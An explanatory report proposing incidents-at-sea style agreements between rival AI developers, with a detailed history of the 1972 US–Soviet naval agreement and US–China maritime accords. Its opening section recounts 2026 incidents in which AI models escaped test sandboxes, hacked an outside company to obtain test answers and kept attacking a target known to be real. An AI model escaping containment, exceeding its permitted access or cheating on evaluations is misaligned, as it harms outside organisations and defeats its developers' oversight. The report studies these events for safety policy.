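# Incidents-at-Sea Style Agreements Between Rival AI Developers

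## What an incidents agreement is and why it is proposed for AI

An incidents agreement is an agreement between rivals on how to handle dangerous events. It sets rules of conduct and provides for a direct communication channel, notifications and regular reviews, but it does not limit what either side may build. The best-known example is INCSEA, the 1972 US–Soviet Agreement on the Prevention of Incidents On and Over the High Seas. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the two countries signed it after several encounters in the late 1960s in which their ships bumped one another and both ships and aircraft made threatening movements.

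Incidents agreements are a type of confidence-building measure, a step that lowers the risk of conflict through misunderstanding without reducing either side's forces or capabilities. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie et al., 2023) reports on a workshop that OpenAI and the University of California, Berkeley held to find measures suited to AI. The participants' list begins with crisis hotlines and incident sharing. *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline* (Ruhl, 2024) notes that the US government's National Security Commission on AI had already suggested an incidents agreement for autonomous systems, modelled on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement. The rivals in such an agreement could be governments, above all those of the United States and China, or frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability.

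### The problem an agreement would address

Suppose a developer finds that its model has behaved dangerously during a test. Its rivals build similar models and test them in similar ways, so they probably face the same hazard and would benefit from a warning. But a warning would also reveal that the developer's safeguards had failed, and perhaps what an unreleased model can do. Staying silent is easier, because the developer would bear all the harm from the warning while its competitors got most of the benefit.

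Something close to this happened in July 2026. On 16 July Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later OpenAI disclosed that its models were responsible. According to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks, using one released model and a more powerful unreleased one. It had switched off the filters that normally block such activity and confined the models to a sandbox, an isolated computing environment without internet access. The models got out through a previously unknown software flaw, then hacked Hugging Face to obtain the answers to the test.

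Anthropic, a competitor, responded by searching its own records for similar events. It began on 23 July and had found three incidents by the next day, according to its report *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The review covered 141,006 test runs. In each incident, a model had gained unauthorised access to an outside organisation's real systems, and the earliest dated from April. The cause was more mundane than at OpenAI. A misconfiguration had left a partner's test environment connected to the internet, while the models had been told that they had no internet access and were in a simulation. One model carried on even after recognising that its target was real.

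A single disclosure led a rival to discover breaches that were up to three months old. Public announcements may not be a reliable way to prompt such discoveries, however, because OpenAI made its announcement after the victim, Hugging Face, had gone public. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had noticed nothing. If Hugging Face had noticed nothing either, it is hard to say what would have prompted OpenAI's announcement and the discoveries that followed. Arnold and Llerena doubt that any US state law clearly required OpenAI to report the breach.

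The announcement also gave rivals too little detail. Three days later, Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) described industry figures publicly questioning the company, including about how the model had rationalised its behaviour. OpenAI replied that it would publish a technical report after its review, but gave no date. An incidents agreement would have named a contact for those questions and set a deadline for answering them.

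Better prevention would reduce the need for warnings but probably not remove it. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) draws on normal accident theory, which holds that severe failures are inevitable over time in sufficiently complex systems. It adds that audits before release may miss some problems.

### The four parts

**Rules of conduct** are things each side promises to do or avoid. The 1972 agreement, for instance, barred simulated attacks on the other side's ships and required surveillance vessels to keep a safe distance. An AI agreement might bar any test of a model's hacking ability until someone has checked every path from the test environment to the internet. Anthropic lists that check among the measures that could have prevented its own incidents. The analogy is loose, because naval rules govern how two crews behave when they meet. AI developers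 seldom meet in this way, and the victims of the July incidents were outsiders.

**A direct channel** connects people who can act. The 1972 agreement used the naval attachés in the two capitals. Urgent messages usually go through a hotline, a direct line between named offices of the two rivals. If the rivals do not trust each other enough for that, a trusted intermediary can receive reports, remove identifying or secret details and pass on the warning.

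**Notifications** tell the other side that a defined event has happened or is about to happen. The navies promised to give notice of actions that might endanger ships or aircraft, normally three to five days ahead. Ruhl suggests an AI agreement could include notice of major training runs and new AI-enabled military systems. Notice after the event would matter at least as much. For example, a company might promise to warn the others within three days if a model escapes its test environment.

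**Regular reviews** bring the same people together on a fixed date whether or not anything has gone wrong. The US and Russian navies were still holding theirs in May 2021, when delegations met in Moscow to go over the past year's encounters between their ships and aircraft (U.S. Navy, *U.S. and Russian Navies Hold Annual INCSEA Consultations in Moscow*, 2021). AI developers would also use the reviews to keep their definitions current. A list of reportable events written in 2024 would probably not have included a model breaking into another company to cheat on a test.

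### How it differs from arms control, a pause and mandatory reporting

Arms control limits what the parties may possess, but INCSEA "does not directly affect the size, weaponry, or force structure of the parties", according to the Federation of American Scientists' summary. This is much of its appeal. Shoker and colleagues observe that states are reluctant to restrict their own capabilities without a guarantee that adversaries will do the same, and confidence-building measures avoid this difficulty because they are often voluntary and easier to modify or discard than a treaty.

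A pause on AI development goes further than most arms control, since it would stop or delay the training of more capable models. Each party would need some way to confirm that the others had stopped. An incidents agreement doesn't require proof about training, but it is also hard to verify, because a party that doesn't report an incident may never be found out. It also doesn't slow the race, so two developers could follow every rule and still build systems that neither can control. If the main danger is the pace of development, an incidents agreement can at most supplement other measures.

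Mandatory reporting is easy to confuse with an incidents agreement because both start from a list of events that someone must report, but they differ in who receives the message. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body through which several large US developers share safety and security information. Its brief *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) distinguishes reporting from sharing. Reporting generally runs one way, from a company to an authority, usually because a law requires it, while sharing runs in several directions, continues without a triggering event and depends on trust. An incidents agreement has elements of both, because a defined event triggers the message, as in reporting, but the message goes to a rival that has made the same promise.

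The current state laws show why a drafter might want both a statute and a voluntary agreement. California, New York and Illinois each require frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents", which the three laws define identically. Three of the four categories of incident require actual harm. The fourth requires that a model deceive its developer in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk, and Arnold and Llerena think it unclear whether the Hugging Face breach qualifies. Even a report that the law requires may go only to a state agency and never reach a competitor with the same weakness. But a statute carries penalties, which a voluntary agreement lacks. The two can also conflict. According to the Forum's brief, companies will limit what they share with rivals if sharing it triggers a duty to tell a regulator.

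### Incidents, near misses and dangerous findings

An **AI incident** is an event in which an AI system's malfunction, misuse, theft or unexpected behaviour causes harm. The breach of Hugging Face is an example. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) sets out the OECD's definition, under which the harms that count are injury to people's health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of rights, and harm to property, communities or the environment.

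A **near miss** is an event that could have caused such harm but did not. The day before its disclosure about Hugging Face, OpenAI described a separate event, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI had paused a pre-release model after it escaped a sandbox and posted to GitHub, a site where programmers share code. This was a near miss if the post harmed nobody.

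A **dangerous finding** is a discovery, made before any incident has occurred, that models can do something hazardous or that a safeguard fails. For example, a company's testers might learn that phrasing requests a certain way gets a model to explain how to make a biological weapon, and suspect that this also works on other companies' models.

Usage varies outside these definitions. The OECD also uses the term "AI hazard" for events or circumstances that could plausibly lead to an incident, which covers near misses and many dangerous findings. The public AI Incident Database indexes harms and near harms together. Shoker and colleagues' workshop did not settle which model behaviours should count as incidents.

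These distinctions matter for an agreement between rivals because the three kinds of event are not equally likely to become public without one. An incident has a victim, who may speak up, but a near miss or a dangerous finding usually has no witness outside the company. Sharing a dangerous finding has the further drawback of revealing how capable the model is. It can therefore mean sharing competitively sensitive information, which includes facts such as prices, release dates, costs or unreleased capabilities that could help rivals coordinate their market conduct.

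### Agreements between companies and agreements between governments

Shoker and colleagues note that either AI companies or governments could carry out the measures on their list. The measures would serve rather different purposes depending on who carried them out.

According to Arnold and Llerena, AI developers know much more about the technology than governments do, and this gap will probably grow because developers tend to use their most capable models internally before anyone outside sees them. An agreement between companies could put one safety team in touch with another that runs the same kind of test and can search its own logs the same day. Governments could not easily match that speed or technical detail. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) presents a draft scheme of this sort, in which organisations would learn confidentially from one another's AI security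 incidents.

A company cannot speak for a state. Ruhl imagines an American autonomous military system that malfunctions in the South China Sea or loses contact with the rest of its swarm. The US military would want to tell its Chinese counterpart that the system's behavior was unintended, and only a government could credibly give that assurance. In another of Ruhl's scenarios, China learns that an AI system from a leading laboratory in a third country is accumulating resources on the world's stock markets and trying to get into critical infrastructure. Beijing and Washington might have only minutes to respond together. Governments can also order companies to act, and they can link the US and China, which company arrangements have not so far done. The Frontier Model Forum has piloted its information sharing among six firms, none of them Chinese.

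Government officials can pass on only what they know, and they will often not know about a near miss inside an AI laboratory unless the laboratory tells them. A channel between Washington and Beijing would therefore depend on companies in both countries reporting near misses to their governments.

### The competition in late 2026

Trust is low both between AI developers and between the US and Chinese governments. Felstead (2025) argues in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that developers face intense commercial pressure to build more powerful systems, which raises the risk of a race to the bottom on safety. Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, describe fierce competition between the two governments over the best models and accusations of AI theft.

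They also report that officials had proposed a notification system for AI incidents that threaten national security. Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel* reports that the White House announced an agreement to set up a communication channel after the leaders met in Washington later that month. EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* reports that on 10 November US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent still described the channel as a plan.

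### What has to be true for the idea to work

The case for applying naval incidents agreements to AI rests in part on their history. INCSEA and similar agreements may have reduced dangerous encounters, or they may have coincided with a period when both sides wanted fewer of them. If they did work, some of the conditions they worked under may be missing in AI. For example, a developer cannot see into a rival's laboratory the way a captain can see the other side's ship.

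It is also uncertain whether a developer can warn its rivals of a danger without giving away a secret. The events of July 2026 are somewhat encouraging, because Anthropic needed little more than the news that models had escaped a sealed test environment to know where to look. Shoker and colleagues similarly argue that safety research and performance research are distinct, so rivals can cooperate on the first while guarding the second. This argument is hardest to apply to dangerous findings, because describing the hazard may mean disclosing the capability.

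Finally, the law has to allow such an agreement. Antitrust authorities have good reason to be suspicious when competitors exchange information in private, and Felstead argues that the risk of scrutiny may deter companies from cooperating on safety even when they can show the benefit.

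## How the 1972 US–Soviet naval agreement worked

NATO and the Warsaw Pact had few confrontations along their land border during the Cold War, but the US and Soviet navies challenged each other often (Bogart 2018, *Book Review*). The deadliest early clashes were in the air, where Soviet forces attacked US aircraft that were collecting intelligence along the Soviet border and sometimes across it. *Managing Sino-U.S. Air and Naval Interactions* (Redden and Saunders 2012) cites an estimate that the United States lost more than 200 airmen this way. The air incidents became less severe once the United States stopped flying over Soviet territory and satellites took over some of the intelligence collection. By then the Soviet Union was building a navy that could operate far from its coasts, so the dangerous encounters moved to the sea.

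Two episodes became well known. In 1967 Soviet warships collided in the Sea of Japan with the US destroyer Walker, which was trying to stop them from interfering with an aircraft carrier's operations (Chai, *Application of INCSEA Principles to the Taiwan Strait*, 2003). On 25 May 1968 a Soviet Tu-16 bomber made several close passes by the carrier Essex in the Norwegian Sea, then crashed, killing its entire crew. *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement* (Pedrozo, 2012) places both events in May 1968 and says they helped bring about talks. But the United States had proposed talks before the bomber crashed, in March 1968 according to the Federation of American Scientists or in April according to David Winkler's dissertation, *Cold War at sea*.

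The Soviet Union took until November 1970 to accept. Redden and Saunders think fear of escalation was probably its main reason for accepting. An air incident usually involved a few aircraft under orders from the ground, whereas a collision in a crowded sea could draw in other ships before either government could intervene. In 1970 the Soviet navy held an exercise with over 200 vessels, which showed how closely the two fleets might have to operate. During the later negotiations, a Soviet interpreter said privately that naval leaders doubted the maturity and ship-handling of some young captains. The Soviet Union also had more to lose, because it now had surveillance ships and a merchant fleet around the world that the US Navy could harass in turn.

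The two sides met in Moscow in October 1971 and in Washington in May 1972. Navy Secretary John Warner and Admiral Sergei Gorshkov signed the agreement on 25 May 1972, during President Nixon's visit to Moscow. According to McKinney's (2019) review of Winkler's later book, *Incidents at Sea*, the planned summit had given the negotiations some urgency.

### What the agreement required

INCSEA consists mostly of rules for captains and pilots. In Pedrozo's summary, Article II requires captains to observe the letter and spirit of the international regulations for preventing collisions (the "rules of the road"). Article III addresses the specific ways the two navies had been endangering each other. Ships operating close together must stay well clear of each other. They must not hinder the other side's formations, or its ships that are launching aircraft or taking on supplies. Formations must not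 manoeuvre in recognised shipping lanes. Surveillance ships may watch the other side, but only from a distance that avoids the risk of collision.

Article III also bans actions that a crew could mistake for the start of an attack. Ships must not simulate attacks, launch objects towards passing ships or shine lights on their bridges. Simulated attacks include aiming guns, missile launchers and torpedo tubes, according to the encyclopedia entry *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*. Under Article IV, pilots must approach the other side's ships and aircraft with caution, and must not simulate attacks, perform aerobatics over ships or drop hazardous objects near them.

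Ships in sight of one another must use agreed signals. A page from a US Navy training manual, *Lifesaving signals*, lists some of them. A ship signals "IR 1" when it is engaged in oceanographic operations and "IR 2" when it is towing survey equipment. A captain who sees "IR 2" knows to keep away from the tow cable but does not learn the purpose of the survey.

Under Article VI, each side must give notice of actions that could endanger ships or aircraft, as a rule three to five days ahead. These notices go out through the international warning systems for sailors and pilots, so they reach everyone in the area, including the rival navy. The two sides exchange information about incidents through their naval attachés, the officers who represent each navy at its embassy in the other's capital. The two navies also promised to meet every year to review how the agreement was working.

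The original text protected only military vessels, and both sides thought it would work better if it also covered others. The first review, in May 1973, led to a protocol, signed in Washington on 22 May, in which each side promised not to simulate attacks on the other's nonmilitary ships.

The agreement had important gaps. It applied only on and over the high seas, so it did not cover disputes in waters that one side claimed as its own. It also had no rules for encounters between submarines, because the United States insisted on leaving them out. Even so, the text became a model for other agreements. The European Leadership Network's *Bilateral military agreements between NATO member states and the Soviet Union* lists twelve NATO countries, including the United States, that signed agreements of this kind. The same organisation's *Avoiding and Managing Hazardous Incidents in the Euro Atlantic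 Area Annex* (2016) lists typical provisions, including a ban on using lasers in ways that could injure a crew or damage equipment.

### Why the negotiators designed it this way

The main dispute was over whether to set fixed minimum distances between ships and aircraft, as the Soviet side wanted, or general rules of conduct, as the US Navy preferred. Moss writes in a U.S. Naval Institute article that agreement was possible only because the Soviet side gave way, with a promise that the two sides could return to the question later. Chai sees the simplicity of the result as a strength. The rules reinforced existing international law, and officers could easily turn them into instructions for crews. Fixed distances would probably also have hindered close surveillance, which neither navy wanted to give up.

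Under general rules, a pilot can fly very close to a ship and still maintain that the pass was safe. In 2016 Vladimir Komoyedov, a Russian admiral turned legislator, complained that the agreement set no minimum approach distance. Moss thinks it may be time to add one. Radar and satellite positioning make distances easy to measure, and a US captain, who must act in self-defence against a show of hostile intent, may have only moments to interpret a fast, low pass. Chai suggests that China and Taiwan would need more detailed rules, and perhaps fixed distances in sensitive waters, because their navies have less experience with international law and foreign vessels. If so, the loose wording of 1972 worked partly because both navies already had similar ideas of good seamanship.

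The agreement did not limit force levels, so each navy could keep building ships and watching the other, with less risk to its own crews. Zhang's *Beyond Competition*, which draws on US government records of the negotiation, is more critical. It argues that each government mainly wanted to reduce incidents in ways that suited its own strategy and tactics, and that the agreement changed the form of the confrontation without easing tension. But INCSEA could succeed without easing tension, because it aimed only to prevent accidents and misunderstandings.

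Chai attributes much of the agreement's success to naval officers running it. Officers on both sides shared customs and technical vocabulary, and could discuss a near collision without also having to discuss Vietnam or Berlin. Civilians were also involved, since the State Department made the first approach and Warner was a civilian official. But Winkler concludes in his dissertation that the navy-to-navy channel did more than conventional diplomacy to change how the two navies behaved. The Soviet Navy also had its own reason to protect the channel. Captain Edward Melanson, a veteran of the US delegation, thought that dealing directly with the US Navy set the Soviet Navy apart from the other Soviet services.

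The officers also had to avoid using the meetings to spy. *Trust Began with a Lie* (Winkler, 2016) reports that Vice Admiral J. P. Weinel, who led the US delegation in 1973, told its members to "take no interest whatsoever in any kinds of secrets", to be completely honest, and to accept that the Russians might sometimes be right. The title refers to a lie Weinel then told. An airline had left the Soviet delegation's luggage in New York, but Weinel told the delegation's leader, Admiral Vladimir Alekseyev, that the Americans were still searching it. Alekseyev took this as candour and told people afterwards how much he trusted Weinel.

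Both navies kept complaints largely out of the press. INCSEA was not a treaty, so the US Senate never debated it, and the annual reviews took place in private. Chai argues that delegates had little reason to make speeches without an audience. Each side also sent its complaints through the attachés well before the meeting, which gave the other time to investigate and made surprises unlikely. The drawback of this privacy is that outsiders have had to rely on what officials chose to disclose.

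The negotiators did not discuss verification. The agreement has worked without inspectors because crews on both ships usually witness a dangerous manoeuvre. Delegates could bring photographs, videotapes, charts and navigation logs to the review. Chai reports that when this evidence showed who was at fault, the offending side usually accepted responsibility and corrected the problem.

### The record from 1973 to 2026

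The statistic most often cited in favour of INCSEA is a fall from about 100 incidents a year to about 40, which Chai takes from Sean Lynn-Jones's 1985 article *A Quiet Success for Arms Control*. There were more than 100 serious incidents a year in the late 1960s, and Navy Secretary John Lehman reported about 40 potentially dangerous ones between June 1982 and June 1983. Pedrozo writes that the fall took place within two years of the agreement, but Chai's figures are more than a decade apart. It is also unclear whether "serious" and "potentially dangerous" mean the same thing.

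The agreement's first major test was the Arab–Israeli war of October 1973. Nearly 150 US and Soviet warships gathered in the eastern Mediterranean to support opposing sides. Pedrozo reports no serious incidents between them and gives the agreement part of the credit.

A dispute in 1980 tested the annual reviews. The Soviet Union had invaded Afghanistan the previous December, and in April the US Navy sent the landing ship Harlan County to observe a Soviet exercise in the Barents Sea. Winkler describes what followed in *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations*. US officials counted six violations of the agreement between 11 and 18 April and protested to the Soviet naval attaché in Washington. After two more incidents, the head of the US Navy considered postponing the review due in Moscow on 12 May. A legal adviser, M. J. Cifrino, argued against postponement because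 it might allow the Soviets to claim a breach and demand a new negotiation, and because the review was the place to seek redress for violations. The delegation went to Moscow and raised its complaints there.

The Americans showed their displeasure by cutting back on hospitality, though the working sessions remained cordial. In 1980 they declined lavish social events outside Moscow, and Soviet delegates objected that their navy had not invaded Afghanistan. The Soviet visitors had toured New York and Newport in 1979, but in 1981 their hosts took them to the Smithsonian museums and a home and garden store in Virginia.

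Lehman said at a 1983 news conference that when a type of Soviet harassment began to form a pattern, the Americans would raise it at the next review "and those practices stopped". He said the US Navy had also changed its procedures after Soviet officers complained about how US aircraft joined up with Soviet bombers that approached American exercises.

Later that year, on 1 September, a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, Flight 007, near Sakhalin Island. Soviet vessels then interfered with US and Japanese recovery operations. The United States protested through the agreement's procedure, and Admiral Sylvester Foley, commander of the US Pacific Fleet, recalled that the harassment stopped. Another American admiral found the Soviet delegation very conciliatory at the 1984 review.

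In February 1988, two Soviet warships rammed two US warships in the Black Sea. The US ships were asserting a right of passage through waters off Crimea that the Soviet Union claimed as territorial. INCSEA covered only the high seas, but the navies discussed the incident at that summer's review anyway. According to McKinney, a Soviet admiral called such US passages unnecessarily provocative, and the US representative, Vice Admiral Henry Mustin, agreed and recommended that the United States back off. The two governments settled the matter in 1989 at Jackson Hole, Wyoming, where the Soviet Union acknowledged the right of innocent passage and the United States accepted that it no longer needed to demonstrate that right so provocatively.

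The agreement's record is weaker after Russia's interventions in Ukraine and Syria. In April 2016 two Russian Su-24 attack aircraft made repeated low passes over the destroyer Donald Cook in the Baltic Sea. The navies held their review in Moscow that June, according to U.S. European Command's *US Navy Statement on INCSEA*, but the close passes continued. In February 2017 an Su-24 flew within 200 yards of the destroyer Porter in the Black Sea, at 300 feet and more than 500 knots. That November a Russian fighter came within 50 feet of a US patrol aircraft. Lehman had said that complaints at the review ended such behaviour in the early 1980s, but they no longer seemed to do so.

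The U.S. Navy's *INCSEA 2018 Statement* (2018) records review meetings between the two navies in Newport, Rhode Island, in July 2017 and in Moscow a year later. The navies skipped 2020 because of the pandemic and met again in May 2021, according to the U.S. Navy. That appears to be the last review that either side has announced. Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, and Winkler wrote that the strain could justify withdrawing from agreements of this kind, though he thought they were meant for exactly such times. Neither government appears to have withdrawn, so INCSEA is probably still formally in force in December 2026, but it is unclear whether the two navies still use it.

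### How much of the improvement the agreement caused

The fall in incidents might have had other causes, such as détente, the easing of US–Soviet relations in the early 1970s. Détente helped to produce the agreement and could have made both navies more careful without it. But it is a poor explanation for Lehman's low count of 40, which comes from 1982 and 1983, when détente had been over for several years and relations were poor again.

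The choice of starting point is a bigger problem. Redden and Saunders report that incidents dropped markedly in late 1968, stayed down through 1969, and rose again in 1970, all before the agreement. They think US expressions of concern were one reason for the drop. The number of incidents could therefore change a lot from year to year, and a comparison that starts from one of the worst periods will tend to show an improvement whatever happens in between. New international collision regulations, which came into force in 1977, may also have made some difference.

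The growth of the Soviet navy also complicates the comparison. More ships in more places would normally mean more encounters and so more incidents. But a navy with ships all over the world is also more exposed to retaliation, so Soviet commanders might have become more cautious even without an agreement.

Even an accurate count of incidents would be hard to interpret without the number of encounters. The following figures are invented, apart from the fall from 100 incidents to 40.

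| Period | Encounters per year | Incidents per year | Incidents per 100 encounters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the agreement | 1,000 | 100 | 10 |
| After, if the fleets meet less often | 400 | 40 | 10 |
| After, if they meet equally often | 1,000 | 40 | 4 |
| After, if they meet twice as often | 2,000 | 40 | 2 |

A drop from 100 incidents to 40 means safer encounters only if the number of encounters fell by less than 60% or increased. If encounters fell from 1,000 to 400, for example, the crews met less often but behaved no more safely. If encounters doubled to 2,000, the risk in each one fell by four fifths.

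It probably did not fall that far. The Soviet navy of the early 1980s was a global force, and Winkler's dissertation describes "several benign years" before changes in US policy and strategy brought the two fleets into greater contact. The risk per encounter had therefore probably fallen by 1983, but by how much is a guess. AI developers can avoid this problem more easily because they can count their own test runs, as Anthropic did in July 2026.

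The better evidence that INCSEA worked comes from particular complaints. The harassment near Sakhalin in 1983 stopped after the United States protested, which neither détente nor a change in the number of encounters can easily explain. The United States likewise changed its procedure around Soviet bombers after a Soviet complaint, which makes the example harder to dismiss as boasting.

Nearly all of this testimony is American, however. McKinney criticises Winkler's history for using almost no Russian sources, and notes that Soviet officials may have believed the Americans were usually at fault. Soviet records might also show whether the navy changed its orders because of complaints at the reviews, or for reasons its officers never mentioned to the Americans.

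## What hotlines, notification treaties and US–China naval agreements show

By the end of 2015 the United States and China had agreed to most of the terms in INCSEA, the US–Soviet agreement, yet their ships and aircraft kept having dangerous encounters. Differences in wording therefore explain little of the difference in results, so the comparison helps show what made INCSEA work. Some hotlines and notification treaties failed in their first crisis, while others have outlasted the arms control treaties of the same period.

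### The US–China agreements

The first agreement was the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement (MMCA) of January 1998. It obliges the two defence ministries to meet every year, with working groups and special meetings as needed, and to keep the discussions confidential. According to *Mitigating Miscalculation* (Alberque, Pomper and colleagues, 2026), a study of missile launch notices and related agreements, the agreement contains no other means of reducing risk. Redden and Saunders write that in these meetings the United States wanted procedures for ships and aircraft operating close together, while China wanted to discuss broader political and military questions.

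Sources give two different reasons why the United States and China did not simply copy INCSEA, and both may be true. Alberque and colleagues say that China objected because such an agreement would imply hostility. David Winkler, a consultant to the US delegation, wrote for the U.S. Naval Institute in December 2023 that the Americans wanted to avoid the phrase "incidents at sea" because of its Cold War associations.

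The MMCA had no system of signals between ships. The Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea (CUES) provided one in April 2014, when 21 Pacific navies endorsed it at a meeting the Chinese navy hosted in Qingdao. CUES is voluntary and does not cover encounters between aircraft. China does not apply it to its coast guard.

In November 2014 the US and Chinese defence ministries signed a memorandum on rules of behaviour for encounters at sea, and in September 2015 they added rules for encounters in the air. The memorandum repeats INCSEA's ban on simulated attacks. A second memorandum covers notification of major military activities but does not require either side to give notice.

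The two countries now had rules of conduct, signals and a yearly meeting to review them. But when the United States tried to apply the rules in the South China Sea, China replied that they did not apply in waters over which it claims sovereignty, which were the waters where the two sides were most likely to clash.

### The record since 2001

Most of the serious incidents have involved US surveillance in China's exclusive economic zone, the area up to 200 nautical miles from the coast where a state controls fishing and other resources. The United States, like most countries, holds that foreign militaries may operate there freely. China regards the surveillance as illegal and threatening.

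On 1 April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with a US Navy EP-3 reconnaissance aircraft about 70 miles off Hainan Island, and the Chinese pilot died. The damaged EP-3 landed on Hainan, and China held its crew for eleven days. The MMCA was already three years old, but the special meeting to discuss the collision did not take place until September. Wider military contacts stopped for more than a year.

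On 8 March 2009 five Chinese vessels, three government and two civilian, harassed the USNS Impeccable, a US ocean surveillance ship, about 75 miles south of Hainan. Pedrozo reports that the civilian vessels tried to snag the Impeccable's towed cable, then stopped directly in front of the ship, forcing it to make an emergency stop. Two months later Chinese fishing vessels came within 90 feet of another surveillance ship, the Victorious, whose crew used a water hose to keep them away.

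The Pentagon later counted more than 180 coercive and risky intercepts of US aircraft between 2021 and 2023, more than in the previous decade, according to Clark's *U.S., Chinese military officials resume talks on operational safety* (2024). Such counts depend heavily on definitions. *Strengthening Sino-US Maritime Crisis Management* (2024), a commentary from RSIS, a research school in Singapore, cites an Asia Pacific Leadership Network count of at least 79 air and sea encounters in the whole region from 2010 to 2023. It also cites a Chinese estimate of about 1,000 US reconnaissance flights over the South China Sea in 2023. If 2023 was typical, the great majority of flights involved no risky intercept.

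Decisions by China's leaders probably did more to change pilots' behaviour than the MMCA talks did. The two sides held no MMCA talks between December 2021 and April 2024, a gap that overlapped with the rise in intercepts. But US officials said in April 2024 that they had already seen less unsafe behaviour for several months. The improvement therefore began before the talks resumed, at around the time of the November 2023 summit at which President Xi Jinping agreed to restore military contacts.

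Politics has repeatedly interrupted the talks. China turned down one of two proposed MMCA meetings in 2019. It suspended the talks in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. Alberque and colleagues quote a 2025 Pentagon report's conclusion that China uses military meetings to punish or reward the United States and does not value them in themselves.

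Countries other than China have also interrupted military contacts. The United States postponed the 1985 INCSEA review from May to November after Major Arthur Nicholson, a US Army officer, was killed in East Germany. *Philippine armed forces back suspension of direct communication with China* (Zhang, 2026) reports that the Philippine defence secretary suspended direct military channels with China in October 2026. But the INCSEA review was only six months late, whereas the MMCA talks stopped for more than two years.

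Contacts have become more regular since 2024, despite setbacks. China's defence minister declined to meet the US defence secretary in November 2024, according to Robertson's *China defense minister declines US meeting, breaking military talks* (2024). The MMCA delegations met in Honolulu in November 2025 and in Hawaii again in May 2026. They met most recently in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November 2026, where they reviewed the past year's encounters under the rules of behaviour and agreed on an agenda for 2027, as Xinhua's *China, U.S. hold military maritime consultative agreement working group meeting* (2026) reports. A separate working group on crisis communications met in Washington earlier that month, according to Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026).

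A US official said Washington wants military communication to last "regardless of broader strategic dynamics", according to the U.S. Department of War, but it is too early to tell whether it will. The Chinese navy described the Shanghai meeting as a way to carry out what the two presidents had agreed, so a quarrel between them could presumably end the communication. The underlying dispute also remains, and the Chinese navy repeated its objection to close-in reconnaissance after the May meeting (Jiang, 2026, *China, US militaries highlight value of good communication*).

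### Why similar rules had worse results

In 2012, before the rules of behaviour existed, Redden and Saunders argued that the international collision regulations, CUES and the MMCA were together already enough to keep ships apart. In their view, China sometimes broke the rules to make surveillance more dangerous and costly for the United States, which might then do less of it. This tactic works only if an accident is possible, so promising to prevent accidents would have meant giving it up.

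They add that the pressures that led the Soviet Union to accept INCSEA were largely missing in China's case. Chinese leaders considered the risk of escalation small and manageable. China could not yet watch US forces around the world, as the Soviet navy had, so it had less to gain from mutual restraint. Its competition with the United States was also growing.

Redden and Saunders thought that some of this might change over 10 to 15 years as China's navy grew and operated further from home. That period is nearly over and China's navy is much larger, but greater capability has not been enough to produce restraint. Alberque and colleagues report a sharp increase over the past decade in incidents that Chinese forces initiate.

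The RSIS commentary, by the visiting researcher Wang Xue, is more sympathetic to China but reaches a similar conclusion. It argues that the existing rules hardly fit "intentional encounters", in which one side sends an aircraft on surveillance and the other sends a fighter to drive it away. Rules for unplanned meetings help much less when one crew is there to obstruct the other than when both would rather avoid each other.

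Winkler accepts that the sovereignty dispute weakens any agreement but adds two other explanations, one of which is publicity. The US Navy used to mark papers for the INCSEA reviews "for US and Soviet eyes only". An American diplomat who attended two reviews in the mid-1980s recalled a Soviet admiral admitting that a pilot had broken the agreement and promising to punish him. Today the other side's commanders are more likely to learn of a complaint from social media. Winkler doubts that a Chinese admiral would admit to bad flying after the Pentagon had publicised the incident.

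This is plausible, but publicity may be a result of the failure as well as a cause. A navy whose private complaints go unanswered has more reason to publish its videos. Keeping complaints private would also do little to change behaviour that the government had ordered. Winkler himself quotes Admiral Samuel Paparo, then the nominee to lead US forces in the region, who believed that Chinese crews had instructions to be more aggressive.

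Winkler's other explanation is that the agreements with China are between defence ministries, whereas Warner and Gorshkov signed INCSEA on behalf of their governments. China's central leadership has repeatedly told its ministry to break off contacts, and Winkler suggests that an agreement between the two governments might carry more weight. Such an agreement might make a suspension more embarrassing, but the leaders who would sign it are the same people who ordered the earlier suspensions.

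Pedrozo, who worked on the MMCA negotiations at the Pentagon, thinks an INCSEA with China would be a mistake. He argues that the agreement would treat the Chinese navy as the US Navy's equal, which could help the Chinese navy gain prestige and a larger budget at home. He also expects China to use the negotiations to demand minimum distances from its coast, as a first step towards ending US surveillance. Since the collision regulations already bind both countries, he sees little for the US to gain.

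Some of these arguments are now dated. When Pedrozo wrote in 2012, the United States had eleven aircraft carriers and China had none in service. The gap between the two navies is now much smaller. The 2014 and 2015 rules also did not clearly lead to the concession he feared, since the RSIS commentary was still calling for minimum distances in 2024.

His point about civilian vessels has held up better. Between 2005 and 2009 most of the harassment came from China's fisheries and oceanographic agencies, which did not answer to the defence ministry, and later from commercial ships. An agreement between navies would not have covered them. The US Coast Guard took part in the November 2025 talks, according to U.S. Indo-Pacific Command's *The United States Indo-Pacific Command hosted representatives from the People's Liberation Army* (2025). Its participation solves little, however, unless China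 also accepts rules for its civilian fleet.

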